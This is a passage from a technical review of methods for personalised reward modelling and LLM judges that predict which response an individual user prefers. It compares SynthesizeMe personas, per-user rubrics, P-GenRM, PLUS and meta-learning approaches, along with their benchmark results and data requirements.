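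These gains are modest. The judge did not significantly beat a rule that always guesses the annotator's most common label. In about a fifth of cases, an annotator disagreed with the majority, and the judge predicted that person's label correctly 36% to 37% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33% on those cases, and always following the majority would have scored zero. Annotators who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict, though a personal judge would be most useful for them. All four LLMs date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may do better.

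A model can also use past comparisons without taking into account which response the user chose. When Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the prompts of reward models trained to read such comparisons, 86% of the models' correct predictions stayed the same.

### Personas inferred from past choices

SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, tries to infer the reasons behind a user's preferences without asking for them. It uses the first 50% of the user's comparisons to form hypotheses, the next 20% to check them, and the last 30% for the final test. For example, the paper prints the personas for user 1118 from PRISM, whose conversations covered a kale salad, the football documentary *Welcome to Wrexham* and the effects of organised religion, among other topics.

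1. **Guess the reasons.** The LLM receives one of the user's past requests and the two responses, but not the user's choice. It writes one to three hypotheses about what this person might like and predicts the choice. For the salad, it might guess that the user wants the recipe at once, without a chatty introduction.
2. **Discard the failures.** If the prediction is wrong, the program throws the reasoning away. It repeats the first two steps ten times on random subsets of the comparisons, and keeps the set of surviving reasons that best predicts the choices held back for checking.
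3. **Write a persona.** The LLM turns the surviving reasons and the comparisons behind them into a short description of the user.
4. **Select examples.** The program repeats the guessing with the persona in the prompt. From ten more trials, it keeps the set of past comparisons that leads to the most accurate predictions on the held-back choices.

The judge's final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples. Ryan and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by up to 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena.

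The checks make SynthesizeMe more careful than asking an LLM to summarise a user, but they are weak when data are scarce. With only two responses to choose from, a wrong hypothesis will still pass its check about half the time. The median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has seven comparisons, which leaves one or two for checking, so several of the ten trials will often tie.

Ryan and colleagues ran the method on User 1118 with a range of LLMs. The resulting personas differ a good deal:

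| LLM that wrote the persona | Main preferences it inferred for User 1118 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Practical information and comprehensive discussion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct, concise answers without much elaboration |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Detailed, practical information in a friendly tone |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Concise answers of immediate use, without AI disclaimers |
| GPT-4o-mini | Balanced discussion that invites further conversation |

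All five personas describe someone who likes helpful answers, which is true of almost everyone, but they differ on length. The persona from Llama 8B implies that User 1118 would choose a short answer over a long one, and the persona from Llama 70B implies the opposite.

The persona from Gemini 2.5 Pro has a different problem. Part of it probably comes from the instruction for writing personas and not from User 1118's choices. It describes a user who appreciates contemporary approaches and cares about art and positive change, and very similar phrases appear in the instruction, which an automatic optimiser had produced for Llama 70B. The optimiser had tried out many instructions on other PRISM users, and this one seems to have picked up details about some of them. A reader can at least spot such an error in a written persona, which would be very hard to do in a vector.

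PRISM also allows a more systematic check of the personas, because its participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from an LLM before they started. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. The match rate was 26.5% for personas from the 3B Llama model, 50.2% for the 8B model and 56.1% for the 70B model. But when the researchers paired personas from the two larger models with random users, the match rate was still 46% to 47%. Only the 70B model had a statistically significant advantage over random pairing, of about 10 points. Most of the matches seem to reflect wishes that many people share.

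The personas may also contribute less to accuracy than the examples do. With Llama 70B, a prompt with only the selected examples did at least as well as one that also included the persona. This weakens the argument that users can read and check the information given to the judge, because a short persona is much easier to check than a set of long conversations.

The prompts transferred between models. In one test on PRISM, Ryan and colleagues had one LLM write the personas and select the examples, and another LLM use the resulting prompts to judge. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of writer. GPT-4o-mini was the best judge and benefited even from prompts written by Llama 3B. A company could therefore build prompts with a cheap model and judge with a strong one, or pay once for good prompts and run a cheaper judge.

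In a separate test, each of seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families wrote its own prompts and did the judging. SynthesizeMe improved accuracy in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena, where they were also the two strongest judges without user information. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had trained them on the public Arena data. Alternatively, stronger judges may have less to gain from a persona, although both models did gain from one on PRISM.

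### Rubrics written for each user

A rubric replaces a general description with separate criteria that a judge can check one by one. If a user's rubric has m criteria, r₁ to r_m, the score of a response y is the share of them that it meets:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ meets } r_j\,]$$

A response that meets three of Ana's four criteria scores 0.75. Each response is scored separately, so the scores can rank any number of candidates for best-of-N. Checking each criterion also shows which one the response failed. A persona by itself provides neither a score nor a list of failed criteria.

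Applying a rubric appears to be easy for an LLM judge. In a check on *Personalized RewardBench*, an LLM judge and human raters both scored responses against the users' rubrics, and they agreed on the better response in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Finding the right criteria is harder, because they have to capture how this user differs from others. For example, *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026), which trains assistants in what to remember, includes Malia, a persona whose tastes change often, and her rubric treats any preference older than two conversations as out of date.

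*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an LLM to write rubrics for individual users. The LLM reads up to ten texts by the user, such as product reviews, and proposes criteria, each about a single feature. A check then removes every criterion that any of these texts fails.

This check alone isn't enough, because a criterion such as "uses clear language" would pass for nearly everybody. The team therefore adds reinforcement learning. Five LLM systems write their own versions of the user's most recent text, and the rubric writer earns a higher reward the better its rubric separates the real text y* from each imitation y′. The main part of the reward is

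$$\Gamma = \prod_{y'} \sigma\big(20\,[S(y^*) - S(y')]\big)$$

If the real text scores 0.1 higher than all five imitations, each factor is σ(2), or 0.88, and the product is 0.53. If it scores 0.1 lower than just one of them, that imitation's factor drops to 0.12 and the product to 0.07. A rubric's product is therefore low unless it scores the user's real text above every imitation.

To test the rubrics, the researchers counted how often a text met all of its user's criteria. The table shows how many percentage points more often users' own texts did so than those of the best imitator:

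| Rubric writer | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | +0.7 | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | +2.6 | +7.8 | +1.8 |

The small trained model beat an untrained model almost thirty times its size on all three tasks. It also produced a usable rubric for at least 99% of users, compared with 82% to 87% for the large model. This is some evidence against the idea that a general model needs only the right information. However, the training does not have to be repeated for each person, since a rubric writer trained on reviews of books and films also worked for new users who had reviewed CDs and vinyl records. It did need a reasonable amount of text from each user. With two past reviews per user, the best imitator met the criteria more often than the user did. Users' own texts were ahead by 0.2 points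 with five reviews and by 2.6 with ten.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the untrained 235B model the users' raw histories and asked it to rate texts from 1 to 5. The ratings were reasonable for Amazon reviews, but on Reddit posts some generic texts scored higher than the users' own, and the ratings of headlines showed no clear pattern. Learning explicit criteria first seems to help, at least with this model.

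All of these experiments used texts people had written, not responses they had chosen. Someone who writes blunt two-line reviews may still want thorough answers from an assistant, so the results are only indirect evidence about predicting choices. The margins are also small. On Amazon, 93.1% of users' own reviews met every criterion, compared with 90.5% of the best imitator's reviews.

### Whether stronger models make better personal judges

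Much of the case for giving judges user context rests on the expectation that they will improve as general models do. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests something close to this by having 54 models infer people's unstated preferences from long records of their daily lives. With the fullest record, the smallest GPT models reached about 51%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same release. Among the Claude 5.5 models, Haiku scored 50.0%, Sonnet 65.1% and Opus 69.5%.

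Newer models were also usually better, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.9%, below the 64.5% of Opus 4.5, and Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5. Developers therefore can't assume that switching to a newer model will improve predictions about users. The benchmark has no questions about which of two chat responses a user would choose, so its scores don't estimate pairwise accuracy.

*PairPref* (2026) tests something closer to judging, because models have to select the reply that suits both a stored preference and the situation. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee. Claude Opus 5 correctly selected the reply recommending a pour-over when the user had enough credit to buy one, and the reply recommending ordinary drip coffee when the user did not. The best model chose correctly in both versions of a situation 66.4% of the time, and the worst 23.6%.

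Two other studies find weaknesses in judges that had plenty of user context. In *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), the best of the LLM evaluators compared with humans recognised 63.9% of the responses that neglected a relevant preference, while the humans recognised 94.4%. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges predicted whether researchers would be satisfied with personalised literature reports. The judges had six examples and the same background material as the researchers, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

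## The case for training a model to read user context

The weak results of off-the-shelf judges don't necessarily mean that user context is useless. General LLMs have probably had little training in predicting one person's choice from information about that person. A developer can supply this training by collecting comparisons from many people, putting each person's context in the input and training the model to predict the choice. The model learns how past choices or a profile bear on a new pair of responses, rather than storing Ana's tastes in its weights, so it should also work for people outside the training data. On this view, developers can combine training with context. The trained model can output a single number, like any scalar reward model, or write an evaluation first.

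### Two sources of error

An early case for this approach came from Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They start from the observation that annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons, partly because a request rarely reveals who is asking or why. The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They therefore split prediction into two steps: infer the context, then compare the responses given that context. Let Δ_c be the true difference in reward between two responses in context c, let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of such a difference, and let ĉ be the context the model infers. Then

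$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the true context. The second is the change in its estimate when it uses the inferred context instead. Suppose Ana wants a short answer about her laptop, and that answer is worth 2 more to her than an explanation. Given that she wants a short answer, the model would estimate this difference as 1.5, but it wrongly infers that she wants an explanation and estimates −1. Its total error is 3, of which 0.5 would remain with the true context and 2.5 comes from the wrong inference. If a model estimates preferences well given the true context, improving it further mostly means inferring that context more accurately.

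GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples for training the judging step. In each example, the context reverses which response is preferred. In one, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and each is preferred under one of two criteria. A model that ignores the context can only guess on these examples, so learning which response most people like doesn't help it.

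The team trained a 7-billion-parameter scalar reward model on these examples and some general preference data. Multifaceted Bench, in the last column, comes from another research group.

| Model, with context | Short criterion | Longer scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before this training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| 7B reward model after this training | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
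| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The gain of almost 11 points in the last column suggests that the model learned more than patterns specific to its training set, but it still gave unusual contexts too little weight. When the prompt asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, it should have disagreed with most of the human choices from Chatbot Arena. The trained model agreed with 51.8% of them, down from 64.8% before training, but GPT-4 Turbo agreed with only 39.3%.

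In a further experiment, closer to personalisation, GPT-4 Turbo played five users with different profiles and chose between responses as each of them. Given the true profile, the trained model predicted 80.3% of these choices, compared with 73.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. With no profile, the trained model's accuracy was 53%. With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from past choices, it was 64% with two choices, 70% with eight and 76% with 32. For one of the five users, accuracy rose only from 53% to 61% with 32 choices. Real people may be harder to profile than characters played by the same LLM that infers the profiles.

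### Learning to use past choices

*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop paper, applies the same idea to feedback from earlier conversations. In its synthetic test, either response can again be the better one, depending on the user. Off-the-shelf LLMs struggled to use the feedback when predicting preferences and when writing responses. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and the paper calls fine-tuning "almost necessary". That conclusion applies to the LLMs of early 2025, and newer ones may need less fine-tuning.

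Like GPO, *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning, but it trains the LLM itself to infer a user's reward function from a few labelled choices.

There is a theoretical objection to this whole approach. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* analyses a very simple transformer, with one layer and linear attention, which reduces M past choices to an average:

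$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\,\phi_j$$

Here φ_j is the difference between the two responses' features, and z_j is +1 or −1 depending on the choice. The network then multiplies this average by a fixed matrix to predict the next choice. Suppose there is one feature, the responses always differ by one unit on it, and a user gives it weight θ. With many choices, the size of the average approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.76 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 4. Doubling the weight increases the average by only about a quarter. No fixed multiplier can be right for both weights, so some predicted probabilities stay wrong even with unlimited examples.

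This limit applies to the paper's one-layer network, so the paper goes too far in presenting it as a fundamental limit of learning from binary choices. Under the same assumptions, the logistic regression used in reward factorization would recover θ from enough choices, and real LLMs have many non-linear layers. The paper proposes adding response times as a remedy, because people decide faster when their preference is strong. But with long chat responses, the time may mostly reflect how much there was to read, and He and colleagues' judges did worse when given a log that included viewing times.

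### Learning to write a personal evaluation

Alibaba's *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed system of this kind. It is a generative reward model, a language model trained to write out an evaluation before giving its scores. The main version starts from Llama 3.1 8B.

Training begins by teaching Llama to reproduce a filtered set of evaluations from OpenAI's o3 model. For each evaluation, o3 receives a user's past choices and, where available, stated preferences, then writes a persona suited to the current request and turns it into weighted criteria. It scores each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion and computes the weighted total.

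The weights can change with the request, unlike a fixed persona. The paper includes two analyses for one PRISM user. For a request for music, helpfulness gets 30% of the weight and creativity 10%. For a question about moral responsibility, creativity is not listed and philosophical engagement gets 15%. But helpfulness and factual accuracy come first in both, and most users would probably want those. The second analysis also contradicts itself, because it describes the user's weight on "values" as jumping to 30 for ethical topics but then assigns values a weight of 5.

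In the second stage, the model practises on a limited number of past choices and has to infer the user's stated wishes. It writes several evaluations of the same pair, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more probable. The reward for an evaluation is

$$R = 0.5 \times \text{process} + 1.0 \times \text{outcome}$$

The outcome reward is 1 if the evaluation gives the user's chosen response the higher score and 0 otherwise. The process reward is an LLM judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covers the user's stated wishes, or wishes that an LLM inferred if the user stated none. The total is the outcome reward plus half the process reward. An evaluation that picks the right response and has a process reward of 0.6 gets a total of 1.3. An evaluation that picks the wrong response gets at most 0.5, even if it covers every wish, so a high process reward can't make up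 for a wrong prediction.

The third stage gradually adds more hard examples and drops the process reward. Accuracy after each stage, on the Chatbot Arena and PRISM portions of Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench, was as follows:

| Training completed | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no user context | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Imitation | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 63.8% |
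| All three stages | 72.7% | 65.3% |

The first row exaggerates the benefit of training because that model had no information about the user. With the prompt that o3 used, the untrained model reached 62.2% on Chatbot Arena and 58.3% on PRISM, so training added about 10 and 7 points.

The outcome reward, given for picking the right response, improved scores more than the process reward. Before the hard examples were introduced, removing the outcome reward lowered the score by 2.0 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.9 on PRISM. Removing the process reward lowered it by about 1 point on each, a difference too small to distinguish from noise on Chatbot Arena, where the standard errors are about 1.5 points or more. With the process reward alone, the model still scored 2 to 4 points higher than with imitation.

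Zhang and colleagues also ran earlier methods on the same data, with 8-billion-parameter models except for o3:

| Predictor | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Scalar reward model with SynthesizeMe prompts | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| o3 with the P-GenRM prompt | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

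P-GenRM outperformed the o3 prompt that supplied its training examples, so it did more than imitate o3. However, its lead over the pooled model on PRISM was only 2 points before averaging. A 70-billion-parameter P-GenRM outperformed the small one by less than a point on each dataset.

The pooled model did worse on a measure that gives small groups more weight. The team sorted the PRISM data by inferred preferences into groups of 18 to 930 comparisons, then averaged accuracy over the groups. P-GenRM scored 65.2%, almost the same as its overall accuracy, while a 70-billion-parameter pooled model fell from 63.4% overall to 60.6%. One would expect this drop from a model that favours majority tastes, but the groups came from the team's own clustering and may not match real minorities.

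### Averaging with similar users

An evaluation written once may rest on a poor guess about the user. P-GenRM can write m evaluations for the user and average their scores. It can also find n other users with similar inferred preferences and evaluate the responses on their behalf. The final score of a response is

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k^{\text{similar}}$$

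The system weights each average equally, however many evaluations went into it. If Ana's own evaluations favour the short answer by an average of 1 point, and those for similar users favour the long answer by an average of 1.5 points, the system picks the long one.

The best setting used 16 evaluations for the user and eight for similar users. Using 32 evaluations for the user alone did almost as well, with 75.6% on Chatbot Arena and 67.7% on PRISM, so including similar users mainly saved computation. Raising the number of similar users to 16 lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly worse than no averaging. With only eight similar users and no evaluation for the user, accuracy was 66.9% and 57.7%, so other people's tastes are a poor replacement for an estimate of the user's own, though they can help correct it.

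Averaging increased the time for the Chatbot Arena test from 14 to 23 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. The increase was limited because the model processes the long prompt once and then writes many evaluations in parallel. The scalar model with SynthesizeMe prompts took 24 minutes. Zhang and colleagues give no time for the plain pooled model, and they acknowledge that a model that outputs a number directly may be faster. P-GenRM also needs three past choices from each user. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 60% with one choice, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth made no difference.

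The team then used P-GenRM to train Llama 3.1 8B to write responses. Three LLM judges rated its responses from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.95 to 3.35, above the untrained 70B model's 3.16. The experiment did not include a model trained with a pooled reward, so some of the improvement may be in general quality.

### A ranking of six models

To test P-GenRM on another platform, Zhang and colleagues used LaMP-QA, a set of Stack Exchange questions, each with a list of aspects the asker wanted the answer to cover. Six LLMs, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, answered the questions. Three LLM judges scored the answers against the lists, and the total scores gave a reference ranking of the six LLMs in each of three subject areas. Each reward model then scored the same answers, with three past interactions per user as context, and its scores gave another ranking of the six LLMs.

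Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between an LLM's two ranks, the correlation for six LLMs is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{6(6^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

The sum of squared differences is always even, so the smallest possible step is 2/35, or about 0.057.

| Model | Arts | Personal life | Society | Average |
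|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.524 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SynthesizeMe | 0.486 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.543 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.600 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| P-GenRM 8B, averaging 12 evaluations | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

P-GenRM beat Qwen3-235B, a model almost thirty times its size, by only one step overall. It was one step worse in arts and one step better in each of the other areas. With six items, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to differ significantly from a random order at the usual 5% level, and none of these correlations does. P-GenRM's six-step lead over the untrained Llama 8B is somewhat better evidence that the training remained useful on a new platform.

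The bigger problem is that the test hardly measures personalisation. Each ranking combines the scores for all users in a subject area, so differences between individuals mostly cancel out. A reward model with no information about users could get a high correlation by recognising which LLMs write better answers. The comparison includes no scalar reward model, pooled or personal, so it can't show whether one would have done as well. The reference ranking also reflects LLM judges' scores rather than users' choices, and two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written some of the answers. The results suggest that P-GenRM's scores remain somewhat informative on unfamiliar questions, but they don't show that it can predict which answer a particular Stack Exchange user would prefer.

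### Training on writing style

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for user data by generating comparisons between texts. For each example of an author's writing, the preferred text is another text by the same author or a lightly reworded copy of the example. The rejected text is by someone else or by an LLM, which sometimes imitates the author. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model explains which text fits the author better, and a smaller model learns from about 17,200 of these comparisons and explanations. Reinforcement learning then trains the smaller model further, with a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text higher, 0 for scoring it wrongly and −1 for a badly formatted answer.

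The trained 7-billion-parameter model was right about 94% of the time on authors outside the training data, compared with 76% to 78% before training, and 92% of the time on kinds of writing absent from training, such as blogs and chat logs. Training by imitation alone reached 82% to 88%, and reinforcement learning alone reached 80% to 84%. Llama 3.1 70B did as well as the trained model without special training, so the main benefit of training is a smaller model that is cheaper to run. RM-R1-7B, a model trained to reason about rewards in general, reached 88% to 90%. Most of the improvement over an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model may therefore come from learning to reason rather than from learning about individuals.

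Three off-the-shelf scalar reward models scored between 63% and 69%. They weren't trained for this task, so their scores are weak evidence of what a scalar model could learn from the same data. The standard test also covers only five authors and, like Qiu and colleagues' rubric experiments, uses texts that people wrote rather than answers they chose.

### Learning which facts about a user to write down

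*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, which trains a summariser to turn a user's history into a short summary and a scalar reward model to predict the user's choices from that summary. Training alternates between the two models. The summariser's reward is the log probability that the reward model, given the summary, assigns to the user's actual choice, so the summariser learns to include whatever helps predict choices.

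On the helpfulness-or-honesty data, PLUS reached 69.4% accuracy with a reward model of half a billion parameters, while the pooled model and VPL both scored about 58%. Summaries from an untrained summariser gave 59.9%. Summaries from GPT-4o gave 59.3%, even with a larger reward model, so a strong general LLM did not pick out the information the reward model needed. PLUS still reached 68.3% when the history contained only the chosen responses, which is closer to ordinary chat logs.

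The researchers also tested a change of topic, training on users who preferred to read about cats or dogs and testing on users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS scored 93.7%, a reward model with the full history in its prompt 72.5%, and VPL 44.8%. An untrained summariser reached 85.8%, which means much of PLUS's advantage came simply from using a short written summary.

Real users were harder to predict. For PRISM participants in the training data, PLUS predicted choices in new conversations with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the pooled model. A non-personalised model that also estimates how much rewards vary reached 61.8%, so personalisation added only about one point. Nam and colleagues report that PLUS and the other personalised reward models performed poorly on PRISM users outside the training distribution. Training PLUS also takes a lot of compute, with two to four H200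 GPUs needed for small models, and the researchers warn that training two models against each other can be unstable.

The summaries can also go to an LLM judge. On 308 new PRISM users, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, while the newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without them. On conversations about controversial topics, the summaries raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 3 points and GPT-4o's by 21.

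## What data each approach needs

A developer collects comparisons once, from many people, to build the predictor. Each new user must then supply some data before the predictor can work for that person. If building the predictor takes T comparisons and each user supplies n, serving M users takes T + nM comparisons. With 100,000 users and five comparisons each, the per-user part alone is 500,000, more than ten times the largest training set in the table below.

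| Predictor | Collected once, from many people | Collected from each new user |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model, Ryan and colleagues | 43,532 PRISM entries or 23,025 Chatbot Arena entries | Nothing |
| LLM judge without user context | Nothing | Nothing |
| LLM judge with demographics, Ryan and colleagues | Nothing | Eight personal details |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe prompts, Ryan and colleagues | Comparisons from 345 PRISM users, to optimise one instruction | Usually 5 to 15 comparisons |
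| VPL, as retested by Wang and colleagues | 7,516 examples from two kinds of simulated user | 4 comparisons |
| Meta-learned weights, *One Adapts to Any* | 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons from 20 Reddit annotators | 50 comparisons |
| One reward model per user, by Shenfeld and colleagues' estimate | Nothing | Thousands of comparisons |

The pooled model can learn even from people who left a single comparison, an advantage the table doesn't show. When Ryan and colleagues added SynthesizeMe prompts to the same training data, they could write them for only 59% of the PRISM entries and 18% of the Arena entries, because the other users had left too little data. Only 1,004 of the 13,383 people in their Arena data had made five or more comparisons, so a predictor that needs five would have had too little data for over 90% of them. People may give more feedback to an assistant they use every day than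 to a comparison site, but the amount of data a method needs from each user still limits how many users it can serve.

### Hidden costs of a prompted judge

A developer can use an LLM judge without collecting preference data, but the judge still benefits from data that others collected. The companies that made the Llama, GPT and Gemini models in these experiments had already trained them on preference data. Nobody outside those companies can check whose preferences that data contains.

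SynthesizeMe also needs data upfront to find a good instruction for writing personas. Ryan and colleagues ran an optimiser on 280 training users and 65 validation users from PRISM. It generated 20 candidate instructions and 20 candidate sets of example personas, then tried combinations of them over 30 trials. A combination scored well if the resulting personas improved predictions for the validation users. The winning instruction also worked on Chatbot Arena without further optimisation, so a developer might need to run the optimiser only once, or could skip this step by reusing the published instruction.

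Checking the guesses about a user requires data every time. A deployed system could skip the benchmark's final test, but it would still use two of every seven comparisons for checking.

### What one more comparison adds

Ryan and colleagues varied the number of comparisons per Arena user from 2 to 15 for a judge with SynthesizeMe prompts. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose by almost 0.8 percentage points for each added comparison, and five comparisons were enough to beat the same judge without personalisation. On the full Arena test, the judge trailed the 70B pooled model by about 10 points. If the trend continued, the average user would have to supply about a dozen more comparisons to close that gap.

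Some of the rise in accuracy could come from a change in which users are included. Each point on the curve covers only users with at least that many comparisons, so the users at 15 comparisons are a small and unusually active subset of those at 2. On PRISM, accuracy did not rise in the same way.

P-GenRM's accuracy instead jumped with the third past choice and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues explain that one choice may be a one-off and two can't establish a pattern, while three allow a minimal check for consistency. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why a fourth choice added nothing, and with standard errors of about 2 points, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. A more useful finding is that with only one or two choices from a user, P-GenRM did worse than the pooled model, which needs none.

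Scalar models with few personal parameters can also work with few examples. The reward model in *FaST* (2025) learns one weight per feature for each user, and on one of its datasets it kept its accuracy with only 16 examples. In *One Adapts to Any*, every method tested became more accurate as new users supplied more examples. With few examples, GPO and VPL, which feed past choices into a shared network, did better than methods that fit new weights for each user. The comparison excluded SynthesizeMe because the combined examples exceeded the model's input limit. Newer LLMs accept longer prompts, but a model that stores a user's tastes in a few weights does not have this limit.

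### Collecting more once to ask less of each user

A larger one-off budget can reduce the per-user one. *One Adapts to Any* uses the same weighted sum of shared functions as reward factorization, with two functions. What it adds is a learned starting point w₀ for the user's weights. When a new user supplies comparisons D_u, the model adjusts the weights in one or a few steps of the form

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha\, \nabla_{w}\, \mathcal{L}(w_0; D_u)$$

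where 𝓛 is the Bradley-Terry loss and α is the step size. Training rehearses this for every known user: it adjusts the weights on 10% of the user's comparisons, measures the error on the other 90%, and changes w₀ and the shared functions to reduce that error. The result is a starting point from which a small adjustment goes a long way. When the researchers trained each user's weights independently instead, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%.

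Another option is to use data from similar users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) simulated a database of 10,000 past users with 50 comparisons each, and new users with only five each. For each new user, the system found the 20 most similar past users and gave an LLM three of their preferred responses to similar requests as examples. The simulated new users liked the resulting answers slightly more than answers based on their own five comparisons, which were about random topics. The gain was small for a database of half a million comparisons, though the paper describes its method as naive.

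*PerSPL* (2026) tries to reduce the number of labels it needs from each user. It predicts how each user would judge a shared pool of unlabelled responses, and trains on those predictions together with the user's real comparisons. Unlabelled responses are easy to collect, but wrong predictions can end up in the training data.

### Why a single choice does not reveal its reason

If a user picks a three-line answer about her laptop over a longer one, she may like short answers, or that answer may have suggested a fix she hadn't tried. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution.

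Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of user. Five comparisons can separate at most 32 kinds. Identifying one of Barreto and colleagues' 8,192 kinds of artificial user takes at least 13 comparisons, even if the user never makes a mistake and every question divides the remaining possibilities in half. Real choices provide less information, because people don't always make the same choice twice and because two responses usually differ in several ways at once.

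Five comparisons from a user can still help because the predictor starts with assumptions about people in general. Some tastes are far more common than others, and only a few matter for any one pair of responses. With fewer comparisons, the prediction depends more on these assumptions and is likely to be worse for someone with unusual tastes.

More comparisons don't help if they all have the same ambiguity. If the longer answer is also the more detailed one in every pair Ana judges, she could make a hundred choices without revealing whether she objects to length or to detail. A developer can ask for her reasons, as He and colleagues did, or choose pairs that separate the possible explanations, as Shenfeld and colleagues did. Without either method, the developer needs comparisons from a variety of requests and responses.

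### People, labels and topics

The size of a dataset therefore says little about its use for personalisation. Many people are needed to learn the range of tastes, many labels per person to learn one person's taste precisely, and many topics to learn whether that taste carries over from recipes to politics. Public datasets tend to have one or two of these:

| Dataset | People | Data per person | Topics |
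|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, as used by Ryan and colleagues | 13,383 | About 2.5 comparisons | Anything the user asks |
| PRISM | 1,500 | About 45 ratings in five or six conversations | Often values and controversies |
| Reddit summaries, as used in *One Adapts to Any* | 40 | About 3,750 comparisons | One task, summarising posts |

PRISM covers many people but has little data about each one. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants in the original study wrote a request, rated up to four responses from different LLMs, and continued the conversation with the LLM they had rated highest. At each later turn they rated two more responses, both from that LLM. A long conversation therefore adds many comparisons on one subject, between responses that may differ very little. Ryan and colleagues suspect that the lack of new subjects is why more comparisons did not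 help on PRISM as they did on Arena, where 15 comparisons can cover 15 subjects. The LLMs also had instructions to stay under 50 words, so PRISM contains little evidence about who likes long answers.

The Reddit data instead contain thousands of labels from each of a few annotators, so a model can learn those people's habits in detail, but only for one task. Adding labels from the same people soon helps very little. When *One Adapts to Any* raised the number of training comparisons from 100 to 150 for each of its 20 training annotators, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.1% for the pooled model and from 69.6% to 69.7% for the meta-learned one. This fits Barreto and colleagues' result that more comparisons can't replace more raters.

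Dong and colleagues judged PRISM too small for modelling individual annotators. Their Reddit data had many labels (179,000 samples) but little disagreement, so they used simulated users to get both many labels and more disagreement. Simulation can produce any number of labels but may cover only a few distinct preferences. Wang and colleagues' version of the helpfulness-or-honesty data, for example, has the same two kinds of user in training and testing.

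### History, demographics and stated wishes

A form with someone's age and occupation takes less effort than a series of comparisons, but it also told most judges less. Ryan and colleagues compared the two on PRISM, with 95% margins of about 1.25 points on each figure:

| Judge | No user context | Demographics | Past choices, best SynthesizeMe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% | 52.2% |
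| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% | 55.2% |
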